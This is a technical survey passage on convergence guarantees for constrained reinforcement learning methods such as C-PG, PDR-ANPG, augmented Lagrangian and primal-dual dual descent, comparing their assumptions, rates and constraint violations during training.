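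For the costs, the proof uses the equality of the excess and ωλ̂(v_k). If a_k is small, λ̂(v_k) must be close to the optimal multipliers of the regularised problem, whose length is at most ‖λ*‖. But the ridge penalty bounds only the square of the distance between them, while the published lemma states a bound on the distance itself. In the example with ω = 0.05, setting p = 0.46 and λ = 1.2 gives a potential of 0.001 and an excess of 0.06, which is above the stated bound of 0.054. Restoring the square replaces 4ε by √(2ωε), which makes the bound exactly 0.06. The stated bound does hold when ω ≤ 8ε, because √(2ωε) is then at most 4ε.

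### Tightening the limit

Training with a lower limit can cancel the bias from the ridge penalty. In the example, a limit of 0.35 and ω = 0.05 put the regularised optimum at p = 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40, which is the best feasible policy for the original limit. The correction loses no return here because it removes exactly the violation that the penalty caused.

In general, the theorem requires lowering each limit by 4ε + ω‖λ*‖. With ε = 0.01, the training limit in the example falls to 0.31. If training then reaches the regularised optimum, the policy has p = 0.36 and loses 0.04 of return. The correction appears with ‖λ*‖² in the 2024 paper, but Montenegro and colleagues give it without the square in their 2025 paper, as the theorem requires. The difference grows with the multipliers, and with a multiplier of 100, the square makes the ridge term 100 times too large.

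The size of λ* is usually unknown, and the Slater bound may overestimate it. At least one policy must still satisfy the tighter limit. Tightening the limit can also raise the optimal multipliers, so the correction should use the multipliers of the tightened problem.

With exact gradients, this removes the violation. With sampled gradients, it ensures only that the expected cost, averaged over training runs, meets the original limit. Suppose the training limit is 0.35 and the expected excess over it is 0.05. Half the runs might end at p = 0.35 and half at p = 0.45. The average would meet the original limit of 0.40, but half the runs would produce a policy that violates it.

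### Why the potential falls

The policy update follows the gradient of the Lagrangian at the current multipliers. This equals the gradient of H_ω only if λ_k = λ̂(v_k). If η_v is at most 1/L_H, the update gives

a_{k+1} ≤ a_k − (η_v/2) E‖∇H_ω(v_k)‖² + (η_v/2) E‖gradient error‖² + (L_H/2) η_v² V_v.

The gradient error, which is the difference between the two gradients, is at most L_3 times the distance from λ_k to λ̂(v_k). The expected square of that distance is at most 4b_k/ω. The policy improves in proportion to the squared gradient when the multipliers are right, but the update can make the policy worse when they are badly wrong.

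The multiplier update then multiplies b_k by 1 − η_λω/2 and adds noise of at most (ω/2)η_λ²V_λ. But the policy has just moved, which changes λ̂ and can increase b_k by an amount that depends on η_v and the squared gradient.

The weight χ keeps this increase from outweighing the improvement in a_k. When Montenegro and colleagues add the two bounds, the squared gradient of H_ω has a coefficient of at most (η_v/2)(5χ − 1), which is negative for χ below 1/5. The gradient error adds a term of order η_v b_k/ω. The multiplier update removes χη_λωb_k/2, which offsets that term only if η_v is at most of order ω²η_λ.

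Gradient domination then converts the squared gradient into progress towards the optimum. The assumption concerns the Lagrangian, but it carries over to H_ω. The gradient of H_ω at v is the gradient of the regularised Lagrangian at λ̂(v), and the minimum of that Lagrangian over policies cannot exceed the minimum of H_ω. With β_1 = 0, the result is

P_{k+1} ≤ P_k − c P_k^(2/ψ) + noise,

where c is proportional to η_v. With a positive β_1, the same inequality holds for P_k − β_1/α_1, with the middle term set to zero when that difference is negative.

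With exact gradients, the noise is zero, and for ψ = 2 the potential shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. For ψ = 1, each iteration reduces the potential by an amount proportional to its square, so each halving takes about twice as many iterations as the one before. With sampled gradients, the potential stops falling once cP^(2/ψ) is as small as the noise. Reaching a lower level requires smaller steps, which slow the whole run.

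For ψ below 2, the proof also requires χb_k ≤ 1 at every iteration. A run that starts with λ = 0 and well above a limit has an initial b_k of order 1/ω, so χ would have to shrink with ω. The published rates assume a constant χ, so they suit runs whose multipliers start near λ̂. The proof also omits the projection of v, so it covers runs in which the parameters stay within their permitted range.

### How many iterations the theorem requires

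Montenegro and colleagues state the rates for two choices of ω. With ω fixed, ε measures the error in the regularised problem. Choosing ω of order ε controls the error in the original problem. The table omits constants and, in all but one entry, logarithms.

| | Exact gradients, ψ = 1 | Exact gradients, ψ = 2 | Sampled gradients, ψ = 1 | Sampled gradients, ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ω | 1/(ωε) | log(1/ε)/ω | 1/(ω³ε³) | 1/(ω³ε) |
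| ω of order ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ |
| ε = 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| ε = 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 trillion | 100 million |

For ψ between 1 and 2, with ω of order ε, the numbers are ε^(−2/ψ) with exact gradients and ε^(−4/ψ−2) with sampled ones. (For exact gradients and a fixed ω, the theorem itself prints the exponent of ε as −2/ψ − 1, but the proof and the authors' table of rates have −2/ψ + 1.)

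The theorem holds with just one episode per gradient estimate, so the last two columns are also sample complexities. A simulator running 10,000 episodes per second would take about 100 seconds to run a million episodes, but more than three years to run a trillion.

The formula for problems without cost limits also explains the sampled rate for ψ = 1. That formula is the smoothness constant times the variance, divided by ε³. For H_ω, the smoothness constant is of order 1/ω and the variance is of order 1/ω², which gives 1/(ω³ε³). C-PG therefore needs no more episodes, in order of magnitude, than an unconstrained method needs to minimise H_ω. The extra episodes required by the constraints come from the factor 1/ω³, which becomes 1/ε³ when ω shrinks with ε.

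The rates do not explicitly include the number of states or actions, and Montenegro and colleagues call them dimension-free. The constants can still depend on the size of the problem through α_1 and the variance and smoothness bounds.

The exponent of 6 matches RPG-PD's but is worse than the exponent of 4 that Gladin and colleagues obtained for finite problems. For finite problems with one constraint, Vaswani and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can do better than order 1/ε² in general. Even with ψ = 2, C-PG is a factor of 1/ε² above that bound, and Montenegro and colleagues leave closing this gap to future work.

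### Why the policy has to move more slowly

With exact gradients, Montenegro and colleagues set η_λ = 1/ω and η_v of order ω. This η_λ cancels the old multiplier out of the update, so λ_{k+1} equals λ̂(v_{k+1}) exactly, and C-PG amounts to gradient descent on H_ω. With sampled gradients, they set η_λ of order ωε^(2/ψ) and η_v of order ω³ε^(2/ψ).

In both cases η_v is smaller than η_λ by a factor of order ω². One factor of ω arises because the multipliers return to λ̂ slowly when the ridge penalty is weak. The other arises because, when ω is small, the error in the multipliers can be large even if b_k is small.

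If ω stays fixed, the ratio of the step sizes doesn't change as ε shrinks, so the method has a single time scale. But the violation bound contains ω‖λ*‖, so reaching an error of ε in the original problem requires ω of order ε. The ratio is then of order ε², or about 1/100 at ε = 0.1 and 1/10,000 at ε = 0.01. The policy changes more slowly than the multiplier here, which is the reverse of the classical methods with two time scales.

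In the two-action example, C-PG also converges with equal step sizes. With both steps at 0.1 and ω = 0.05, p and λ still circle the optimum about once every 63 iterations, but the circle now shrinks. Each iteration multiplies the squared distance to the optimum by 1 − 0.1ω = 0.995 on average, so the distance falls by about 0.25 per cent per iteration.

| ω | Step for p | Step for λ | Final p | Iterations to cut the distance tenfold |
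|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 920 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 9,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.45 | 114 |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.405 | 114 |

The last two rows use step sizes that the proof permits, and their iteration counts apply once p is above 0.4. Below that limit, λ is zero and p rises by only η_v per iteration. Starting from 0.3, p takes about 100 iterations to reach the limit at ω = 0.05 and about 1,000 at ω = 0.005, so the smaller bias still requires ten times as many iterations.

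All four runs converge faster than the rate for ψ = 1. The Lagrangian in the example satisfies domination only with ψ = 1, but the quadratic penalty gives H_ω enough curvature to satisfy it with ψ = 2. Montenegro and colleagues considered making the domination assumption about H_ω directly, but decided against it because the assumption would then depend on ω, and known results about policy classes would no longer establish it.

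### What the theorem leaves out

Like any last-iterate guarantee, this one doesn't limit the costs incurred during training. Suppose a run in the example starts at p = 0.9 with the matching multiplier of 10 and uses the steps from the third row of the table. Then p takes about 190 iterations to come within 0.01 of its final value. Over those iterations, it averages about 0.57 and never falls to the limit of 0.4.

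For a single training run, the bound on the expected excess only limits the probability of a large excess. If the expected excess is at most 0.05, a run has at most a 10% chance of ending with an excess of 0.5 or more, but the theorem gives no way to tell which runs will.

Limits on expected cost don't control individual episodes either. C-PG can instead limit a measure of risk, such as the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. It does so by writing the measure as the minimum, over an auxiliary number y, of

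y + E[(C − y)⁺]/0.1,

where C is the total cost of an episode, and training y along with v. In the example, a limit of 0.4 on this measure allows p to be at most 0.04. With parameter-based exploration, the worst 10 per cent also reflects unlucky draws of the policy parameters. The convergence theorem does not cover this version in general, because the Lagrangian may no longer be smooth or satisfy gradient domination.

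The residual β_1/α_1 remains however long training lasts. In their conference slides, Montenegro and colleagues include it in the final bounds, as β_1/α_1 in the bound on the shortfall in return and 4β_1/α_1 in the bound on the excess cost. Under Fisher non-degeneracy with γ = 0.99, a root-mean-square fitting error of 0.01 in the advantage function makes the residual 1. The bound on the excess cost is then at least 4, which gives little assurance if the cost limit is 5.

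## 2024 to 2026: guarantees under weaker assumptions

C-PG's guarantee depends on gradient domination, which researchers usually prove for general policy classes by assuming Fisher non-degeneracy. Most last-iterate results for finite problems assume coverage instead. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues objected that coverage is hard to satisfy in practice and that the extra conditions on general policy classes are too restrictive. By then, newer methods had dropped some of these assumptions or obtained faster rates from them.

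### How restrictive the assumptions are

Coverage means that episodes can start in every state. This is usually possible in a simulator, but not for a robot that always starts at its charging dock. Proofs about ordinary gradients need coverage because the gradient weights each state by the time the policy spends there. Suppose the robot can stay at the dock for a reward of 0 or enter a room where button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives −1. Its current policy is to stay, and to press B if it enters the room. The gradient for the buttons is zero because the robot never enters the room, and the gradient for leaving the dock is negative because leaving leads to B. The policy is therefore a stationary point, although leaving and pressing A would be better. If some episodes started in the room, the gradient would move the policy toward pressing A.

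Fisher non-degeneracy requires the Fisher matrix F to be at least some μ_F > 0 in every direction, for every policy in the class. Lu and colleagues point out that log-linear policies do not meet this condition, citing Proposition C.4 of a 2025 paper by Ni and Kamgarpour. For example, the two-action policy p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) is log-linear with one parameter, and its Fisher information, p(1 − p), tends to zero as the policy becomes deterministic, so no positive μ_F works for all θ. The gradient-domination constant of softmax policies vanishes in the same way, so Lu and colleagues list C-PG's rate for finite problems as depending on potentially unbounded constants.

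In *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) accept that softmax policies may violate the condition when they are nearly deterministic, but argue that confining the parameters to a finite interval restores it. This works for the one-parameter policy, but not for a softmax table with one parameter per state-action pair. Adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged, so F is zero in that direction for any interval.

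F also averages over the states that the policy visits. If each state has its own parameters, as in a tabular policy, F is zero for the parameters of any state the policy never reaches. Fisher non-degeneracy therefore requires every tabular policy to visit every state, which is what coverage was meant to ensure. Policies that share parameters across states can satisfy this condition without visiting every state, because the visited states may already determine every parameter.

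### Why hyperpolicies escape only part of the criticism

Parameter-based exploration avoids the problem with F. The argument here is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem in any of these papers. Take a Gaussian hyperpolicy with mean ρ and a fixed variance σ² in every component. A draw θ = ρ + ε has score ε/σ², so the Fisher matrix is

E[εεᵀ]/σ⁴ = I/σ²,

where I is the identity matrix. It is the same for every ρ, so μ_F = 1/σ². The deployed policy may be fully deterministic and may never visit some states, because the randomness lies in the parameters and every episode draws all of them.

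But Fisher non-degeneracy implies gradient domination only if a weighted sum of the score's components also fits the advantage function well. For a hyperpolicy, the choice of θ is the only random decision in an episode that the learner controls. Its advantage is the expected result of using θ, compared with the average over the hyperpolicy. The score is linear in θ, so the condition requires the Lagrangian to be almost linear in the policy parameters, all the way to the region where the best hyperpolicy draws them. If D is the greatest distance between two permitted values of ρ, the bound becomes

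gap ≤ D ‖gradient‖ + √ε_bias,

where ε_bias is the mean squared error of the linear prediction in that region.

The earlier two-step task, with a = θs and an optimum at θ = −1, shows how demanding this is. At ρ = −0.5 and σ = 0.1, the gradient of the expected return is −1.56, so a linear prediction puts the gain from moving ρ to −1 at 0.78. The true gain is 0.33. The root-mean-square error √ε_bias is 0.48, which is larger than the true gain, so the bound gives no information. Gradient domination still holds in this task, but it follows from the convexity of the expected loss in θ. A neural-network policy is unlikely to offer either near-linearity or convexity over long distances, so the approximation error is the real obstacle to a global guarantee for parameter-based exploration.

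### PDR-ANPG: fewer episodes for general policies

Mondal and Aggarwal's algorithm, PDR-ANPG, still assumes Fisher non-degeneracy and uses it to reduce the number of sampled episodes. Like RPG-PD, it adds an entropy term for the policy and a ridge penalty for the multiplier, both with weight τ, and updates the policy and the multiplier once per iteration. The policy can be a neural network and the state space can be infinite, but the action set must be finite and the theorem covers only one constraint.

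Each policy update follows the natural gradient, which PDR-ANPG estimates by least squares instead of inverting F. It chooses weights so that a weighted sum of the score's components matches the advantage function divided by 1 − γ as closely as possible. An inner loop of H accelerated stochastic gradient steps solves this problem approximately. F is the curvature of the least-squares problem, so Fisher non-degeneracy ensures a unique solution and fast convergence.

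The entropy term −τ log π(a|s) makes the advantage function unbounded for rare actions. RPG-PD avoids this by giving every action a minimum probability, which a general policy class may not allow. PDR-ANPG instead averages its gradient estimate over all actions in the sampled state, weighted by their probabilities. The product p(log p)² never exceeds 0.55, so rare actions contribute little to the variance. Every inner step needs one simulated run per action from the same state, plus two more, so ten actions require 12 runs. The simulator must also be able to return to a chosen state.

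The inner loop can be short because the least-squares updates are linear. Their average over the sampling noise follows the same path as updates with exact gradients, so the bias of the estimated direction shrinks exponentially with H, and H of order log(1/ε) is enough. Mondal and Aggarwal note that the usual bound on the bias shrinks only as 1/√H.

The proof follows the same kind of distance from the regularised optimum as RPG-PD's, written Φ_k. Apart from the error of the inner loop, after k updates with step size η,

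Φ_k ≤ e^(−ητk) Φ_0 + √ε_bias/τ + (η/τ) × constant.

The errors in return and cost are of order √Φ_k + τ. If ε_bias is zero, setting τ = ε and η = ε³ makes both terms of order ε. The number of updates is then of order 1/(ητ) = 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ for RPG-PD.

A nonzero ε_bias leaves an error of order ε_bias^(1/6) however long training lasts. If ε_bias, a mean squared fitting error, is one in a million, the remaining error is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Mondal and Aggarwal suggest using an upper bound when ε_bias is unknown, and cite one of order m^(−1/8) for a two-layer network of width m. The bound on the remaining error is then of order m^(−1/48), so halving it requires a network 2⁴⁸ times as wide. This bound may be very loose, but no theorem gives a useful one.

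For classes with a fixed ε_bias, the paper gives a sample complexity of order 1/ε² once ε is below ε_bias^(1/6) and describes this as optimal. But in that range the ε_bias^(1/6) term dominates the total error, so the extra episodes that a smaller ε requires hardly improve the policy.

The constants also depend heavily on μ_F. The constant in the bound on Φ_k grows as 1/μ_F³, and in the two-action example with θ between −7 and 7, the theorem's formula gives about 300,000 inner steps per policy update at ε = 0.1. The algorithm confines the multiplier to an interval but does not confine θ, so it does not ensure that a softmax policy stays where μ_F is positive.

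### The augmented Lagrangian method

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, published in May, adapted a classical method that combines multipliers with a quadratic penalty. In the notation for costs, the function to minimise is

L_β(θ, λ) = J_0(θ) + (β/2) Σ [((J_i(θ) − b_i + λ_i/β)⁺)² − (λ_i/β)²],

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is C-PG's primal function H_ω with ω = 1/β. C-PG reduces the bias of the penalty by making ω small, which makes the problem harder to optimise. The augmented Lagrangian method keeps β fixed and removes the bias by adjusting λ.

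Each outer iteration minimises L_β approximately for the current multipliers, then moves every multiplier halfway to (λ_i + β × excess cost)⁺. In the two-action example with β = 10, the exact minimiser is

p = 0.4 + (1 − λ)/10.

The multiplier λ starts at 0 and rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while p falls from 0.5 to 0.45, 0.425 and 0.4125. Both errors halve at each iteration, without oscillation. At the optimal multiplier λ = 1, only p = 0.4 minimises L_β, whereas every policy minimises the ordinary Lagrangian. The quadratic term therefore lets the method find the right random policy without an entropy term.

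In the inner problem, the gradient of L_β equals the gradient for a reward of r minus each cost times the weight (λ_i + β(J_i − b_i))⁺. This weight depends on the cost of the current policy, so, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward changes at every inner step, and convergence proofs that assume a fixed reward don't apply. But L_β is convex in the visitation frequencies, and Lu and colleagues use this to prove that projected Q-ascent reaches the global minimum of L_β. Projected Q-ascent adds a multiple of the action values to the action probabilities in each state, then projects the result back to valid probabilities.

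This proof assumes coverage. The step size is proportional to the smallest starting probability ρ_min, and the error after K inner steps is of order 1/(ρ_min² K). With 21 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, the proof's formula gives about 14 million × L/δ steps to solve one inner problem to accuracy δ, where L is the inner problem's smoothness constant. Lu and colleagues call the strong dependence on ρ_min a main limitation of the result.

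The general theory of augmented Lagrangians gives an error of order 1/√T after T outer iterations, so reaching an error of ε takes order 1/ε² outer iterations. Iteration t must solve its inner problem to accuracy of order 1/t², which takes order t² inner steps. The total is of order T³ inner steps, or 1/ε⁶. This guaranteed rate is far slower than the halving at each iteration in the two-action example.

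The second theorem covers log-linear policies and has the same rate. After each step of projected Q-ascent, the algorithm fits a log-linear policy to the result by a form of logistic regression. The theorem requires the fitting error to be at most of order ε¹⁶. (The printed theorem has 1/ε¹⁶, but the proof uses ε¹⁶.) At ε = 0.1, ε¹⁶ is 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. The assumption as printed also bounds the cross-entropy between the target policy and the fitted one. Cross-entropy can't be smaller than the target's own entropy, so any clearly random target would violate the assumption. The intended measure is presumably the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the paper says that a complete set of features gives zero error, which is true of that divergence.

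The experiments are more encouraging than these constants. In Constrained Cliff World, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a chasm, the method converged without visible oscillation, as did RPG-PD and the dual method of Ying and colleagues. With 60 features, fewer than the number of state-action pairs, the method's log-linear version reached the optimal policy, while ReLOAD and the log-linear version of RPG-PD did poorly. PPO-Lag, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, did about as well but has no guarantee. Lu and colleagues report results comparable to those of PPO-Lag and CPO on continuous control tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, but neither theorem covers the policies they used there.

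### Dual descent without coverage

In their October paper, Lu and colleagues returned to dual descent. As in the method of Ying and colleagues, entropy ensures that each set of multipliers has exactly one best policy π_λ and that the dual function is smooth. The slope of the dual function in λ_i is the excess cost of π_λ for constraint i.

The smoothness constant of Ying and colleagues grows without limit if some policy rarely visits some state. The new proof measures the change in π_λ separately in each state. If one multiplier changes by δ, the optimal action values in any state change by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the logarithms of the action probabilities by at most 2δ/(τ(1 − γ)), even if the policy never visits that state. For m constraints, the resulting smoothness constant is m/(τ(1 − γ)³).

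The multipliers follow the same kind of update as in C-PG, with step size η_λ and a ridge penalty of strength ω, within an interval given by Slater's condition. The penalty makes the effect of old errors decay at rate η_λω. Without it, errors in the slope accumulate over the whole run, and the proof requires order 1/ε⁴ policy updates. When τ, ω and η_λ are all of order ε, the penalty reduces this to order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This matches the rate of Ying and colleagues without assuming coverage or using Nesterov acceleration.

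### One policy step per multiplier update

Dual descent still solves an inner problem before each multiplier update. Lu and colleagues show that a single policy step can replace this inner loop if it starts from the previous policy. Each step then moves the policy toward a target, π_λ, which shifts slightly whenever the multipliers change.

Each policy step is the one from the inner loop of Ying and colleagues, which computes the new action probabilities from the old policy's action values alone. Let Φ_t measure the distance from the policy to its target, by errors in action values and log-probabilities. One step gives

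Φ_{t+1} ≤ ((1 + γ)/2) (Φ_t + drift),

where the drift is proportional to the change in the multipliers. At γ = 0.9, each step removes at least 5 per cent of the distance, so the policy settles at most 19 drifts behind its target. At γ = 0.99 this grows to 199. Smaller multiplier steps reduce the drift, and with it the lag.

The rate follows from the way this lag affects the final policy. Leaving out constants, the drift is of order η_λ and causes an error of order η_λ/τ in the slope of the dual. That produces an error of order η_λ/(τω) in the multipliers. A policy computed from slightly wrong multipliers magnifies their error by 1/τ, so the final error is of order η_λ/(τ²ω). With τ and ω of order ε, keeping the final error at ε requires η_λ of order ε⁴. The multipliers need about 1/(η_λω) updates to converge, which is 1/ε⁵. (The paper's text gives the change in the multipliers as order η_λω,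 but its rates correspond to order η_λ.)

A second analysis relies on the policy step converging much faster near its target. The target maximises the regularised return, so a policy whose log-probabilities are off by a small amount e loses return only in proportion to e². The next policy depends on the old policy only through the old policy's action values, so the error in those values is also of order e². One step takes the error in the log-probabilities from e to at most e²γ/(1 − γ), and K steps take it to order e^(2^K).

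The lag is then of order (η_λ/τ)^(2^K) instead of η_λ. Repeating the calculation gives

number of policy updates of order 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K).

For K = 1 this is 1/ε^3.5. The algorithm must begin close to its first target, so it runs on the order of log(1/ε) policy steps before it starts updating the multipliers. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors but includes the K policy steps per multiplier update.

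| Policy steps per multiplier update | Exponent of 1/ε | Policy updates at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, first analysis | 5 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 3.5 | 10 million |
| 2 | 2.75 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 170,000 |
| 4 | 2.1875 | 95,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second and third steps, so a user can fix K at 2 or 3 and avoid deciding how accurately to solve each inner problem.

The faster rates hold only while the policy stays close to its target. For K = 1 and γ = 0.9, the proof requires that no update can shift the target's log-probabilities by more than 1/36. With one constraint and the experiments' value of τ = 0.0001, this limits each change in the multiplier to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

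### The recovery steps

After the last multiplier update, the algorithm fixes the multipliers, returns to its initial policy, runs J more policy steps and deploys the result. The theorem covers this deployed policy, not the one that tracks the target during training. J is of order log(1/ε), so the extra steps add little to the total. At γ = 0.9, the general bound on the error shrinks by 10 per cent per step, to about 0.5 per cent of its initial value after 50 steps. At γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 per cent of its initial value after 50 steps.

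"Last iterate" here therefore means a single deployable policy, rather than a mixture, computed from the last multipliers. Its quality depends on the multipliers being very accurate. The bound multiplies their error by the smoothness constant, which is 100,000 with one constraint, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

### Data from states the policy never visits

The theorems assume exact action values in every state, including states that the current policy never reaches. An agent that learns from its own episodes has no data about those states. In the robot example, button A has a higher action value than button B, but the robot can estimate these values only by entering the room. The new analysis no longer requires coverage from the starting distribution, but in practice the agent still needs data from every state.

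In the extension to log-linear policies, Lu and colleagues fit the action values on a fixed set of state-action pairs, chosen from the features alone. Earlier analyses fit them on states that the current policy visits, so the fit may be poor in states that the best policy visits. With d features, a fixed set of at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs (1,830 for 60 features) is enough to keep the error at every other pair within about √d times the best possible error. Estimating the action values on this set requires starting episodes at each pair in it, which a simulator allows but a physical robot usually doesn't.

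### What the October experiments test

Lu and colleagues' method converges on the one-state problem where they show NPG-PD oscillating, but this doesn't test tracking. In a one-state problem, the values of actions differ only by their immediate rewards, so a single policy step solves the inner problem exactly.

Two larger problems do test tracking. Constrained Cliff World has 21 states and four actions. Constrained Deep Sea Treasure has 25 states and two actions, and the agent must reach a treasure while limiting its contact with two mines. The new method used one policy step per multiplier update, with 50 warm-up steps, 950 multiplier updates and 50 recovery steps. The other methods had about the same number of policy updates. For each method, the researchers searched a grid of settings and, among those with a final violation of at most 0.001, kept the one with the smallest return gap. In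 this comparison, the new method converged fastest and without oscillation.

Episodes in both problems start in a uniformly random state, so coverage holds and the experiments don't show how the method behaves without it. The experiments also use larger step sizes than the proof allows. In Deep Sea Treasure, where γ = 0.9, even the smallest multiplier step in the search, 0.0001, breaks the condition on the target's movement whenever the cost is more than 0.0014 away from its limit. With steps small enough for the proof, 950 updates could change the multiplier by only 0.00013 in total. The method evidently works with step sizes well above those its theorem covers, at least on small problems with exact values.

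### Comparing the rates

The table lists the number of policy updates, made with exact returns and costs, separately from the number of sampled episodes. A dash means the theorem gives no count for that quantity. All entries omit constants and logarithms, and all methods except C-PG rely on Slater's condition.

| Method | Policy class | Constraints | Main assumptions | Exact updates | Sampled episodes |
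|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PG (ψ = 1) | Policies or hyperpolicies, continuous actions allowed | Several | Saddle point, gradient domination | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ |
| PDR-ANPG | General, finite actions | One | Fisher non-degeneracy, no fitting error | – | 1/ε⁴ |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Table | Several | Coverage | 1/ε⁶ | – |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Log-linear | Several | Coverage, fitting error of order ε¹⁶ | 1/ε⁶ | – |
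| Dual descent with inner loop | Table | Several | None further | 1/ε² | – |
| Primal-dual, K policy steps | Table | Several | Accurate first policy | 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) | – |
| Primal-dual, K policy steps | Log-linear | Several | Fitting error of order ε⁴ | 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) | – |

C-PG is the only method in the table whose theorem covers continuous actions or hyperpolicies. The others need a finite set of actions. Most also rely on entropy, which has no effect on a Gaussian hyperpolicy of fixed variance because it is constant. The progress since C-PG is therefore in action-based exploration.

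Lu and colleagues say their comparison table counts policy gradient evaluations throughout, but for general policies it compares sampled-gradient rates of 1/ε⁶ for C-PG and 1/ε⁴ for PDR-ANPG with their own exact-gradient rate of 1/ε^3.5. With exact gradients, C-PG needs only 1/ε² updates where gradient domination holds. The table therefore doesn't establish that the new method is faster than C-PG. The new method's advantage over C-PG is that it covers log-linear policies.

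The fitting errors in that table are not comparable either. PDR-ANPG requires a mean squared error of ε⁶, which allows a typical error of ε³. The October requirement is stricter, since it limits the largest error over all states and actions to ε⁴. Mondal and Aggarwal's own table has a similar problem. It lists sample counts, but the 1/ε² for Ying and colleagues is a count of exact updates. It also lists C-PG as 1/ε⁷, but the published theorem gives 1/ε⁶.

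The October result's 1/ε^3.5 counts policy updates, not samples, and a rough calculation suggests that the number of samples could be much larger. If the action values may be wrong by at most order ε⁴, estimating each one by averaging independent episodes takes order 1/ε⁸ episodes. Over order 1/ε^3.5 updates, this comes to order 1/ε^11.5 episodes, before multiplying by the number of state-action pairs. The calculation assumes that every estimation error pushes in the worst direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so a better analysis could lower the exponent considerably.

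The lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, of order 1/ε², applies only to the number of samples. Methods with exact gradients can need fewer updates, as in the log²(1/ε) results, because each exact update uses information that would take many episodes to collect. Intuitively, the bound is of order 1/ε² because halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many episodes. For example, if each episode costs 0 or 1 and the expected cost is near 0.4, estimating it with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,400 episodes, and a standard error of 0.005 takes about 9,600.

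Among the last-iterate results for general policies, PDR-ANPG comes closest to the bound but still exceeds it by a factor of 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, PDR-ANPG needs 100 million episodes, while the bound is 10,000. Mondal and Aggarwal had already reached order 1/ε² in another 2024 paper, but their guarantee covers only a policy drawn at random from the run. For problems without constraints, Fatkhullin and colleagues proved a last-iterate guarantee at the same rate in 2023. Mondal and Aggarwal believe that this approach does not extend to CMDPs, so it remains open whether a last-iterate guarantee for general policies must require more episodes than an average one.

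## Constraint violations during learning

A last-iterate guarantee does not limit the costs incurred during training, which depend partly on the kind of exploration. A policy and a hyperpolicy with the same expected cost can spread that cost very differently over episodes. This difference cannot be seen in one-step episodes.

### The same expected cost, spread differently

In a version of the example with 100 steps per episode and no discounting, the limit of 0.4 applies to the average cost per step. If a policy plays A with probability 0.4 at every step, its costs largely even out within an episode. An episode's average cost per step then has a standard deviation of √(0.24/100), or about 0.05, and only about 2 per cent of episodes average more than 0.5.

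A hyperpolicy that draws "always A" with probability 0.4 and "always B" otherwise also has an expected cost of 0.4, but its cost is 1 in 40 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. If the cost is electricity, only the total matters, so the hyperpolicy and the random policy are equally good. But if the cost is heat in a motor that burns out above 0.6, the hyperpolicy destroys the motor in 40 per cent of episodes, while the random policy almost never does.

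The spread also affects training, because the multiplier update uses an estimate of the expected cost. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes 24 episodes with random actions and 2,400 with the hyperpolicy.

Episode costs vary widely under parameter-based exploration in the example because there are only two deterministic policies, and neither is close to the limit. If the policy can observe the time step, it can play A for the first k steps and B afterwards. A hyperpolicy that draws k around 40 with a standard deviation of 3 then gives episode costs with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is less than with random actions. Redrawing the policy every ten steps within an episode also reduces the standard deviation, from 0.49 to 0.15.

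### When parameter noise is safer

For a linear policy a = θs with a cost of a² per step, action noise of variance σ² makes the expected cost in state s equal to θ²s² + σ², while parameter noise of the same variance makes it θ²s² + σ²s². Parameter noise therefore adds less expected cost than action noise when |s| < 1 and more when |s| > 1. It adds none at s = 0, where a good controller keeps the state most of the time.

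These figures leave out the effect of the noise on later states. The dynamics of the earlier two-step task, where the state starts at 1 and each action adds to it, show this effect when run for 100 steps with θ = −0.5 and σ = 0.2. Action noise keeps pushing the state away from zero, and the expected total cost is about 5.6. With parameter noise, the state usually decays to zero undisturbed, and the total cost of a typical episode is about 0.33.

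But a draw of ε multiplies the state by 0.5 + ε at every step, so the controller drives the state away from zero whenever ε is above 0.5. This happens in about one episode in 160. At ε = 0.6 the state grows by 10 per cent per step, and the episode's cost is about nine million. A batch of 100 episodes has a better than even chance of containing no unstable draw, so the estimated cost can be low even though the expected cost is enormous. Halving σ to 0.1 makes unstable draws much rarer, at about one in 3.5 million.

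Parameter noise is thus safer if practically every controller it can produce is stable. Otherwise, action noise is safer, because it disturbs a stable controller without replacing it. With parameter-based exploration, however, the agent can test the drawn parameters before the episode begins, either in a simulator or against a stability condition, and draw again if they fail. Rejecting draws changes the parameter distribution, so the gradient estimate must use the score of the new distribution.

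### Limiting risk instead of expected cost

Under a limit on expected cost, the two 100-step cases above count as equally safe. Montenegro and colleagues also let C-PG limit three other measures that distinguish the two cases. Let C be the total cost of an episode.

- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of C over the worst episodes, which make up a share 1 − α of all episodes.
- Mean-variance is E[C] + κ Var[C], where κ sets the weight of the variance.
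- A chance constraint limits the probability that C reaches a threshold n.

All three have the form

minimum over y of E[f(C, y)] + g(y),

where y is the auxiliary number from the earlier formula for the worst 10 per cent of episodes.

| Measure | f(C, y) | g(y) | Best y |
|---|---|---|---|
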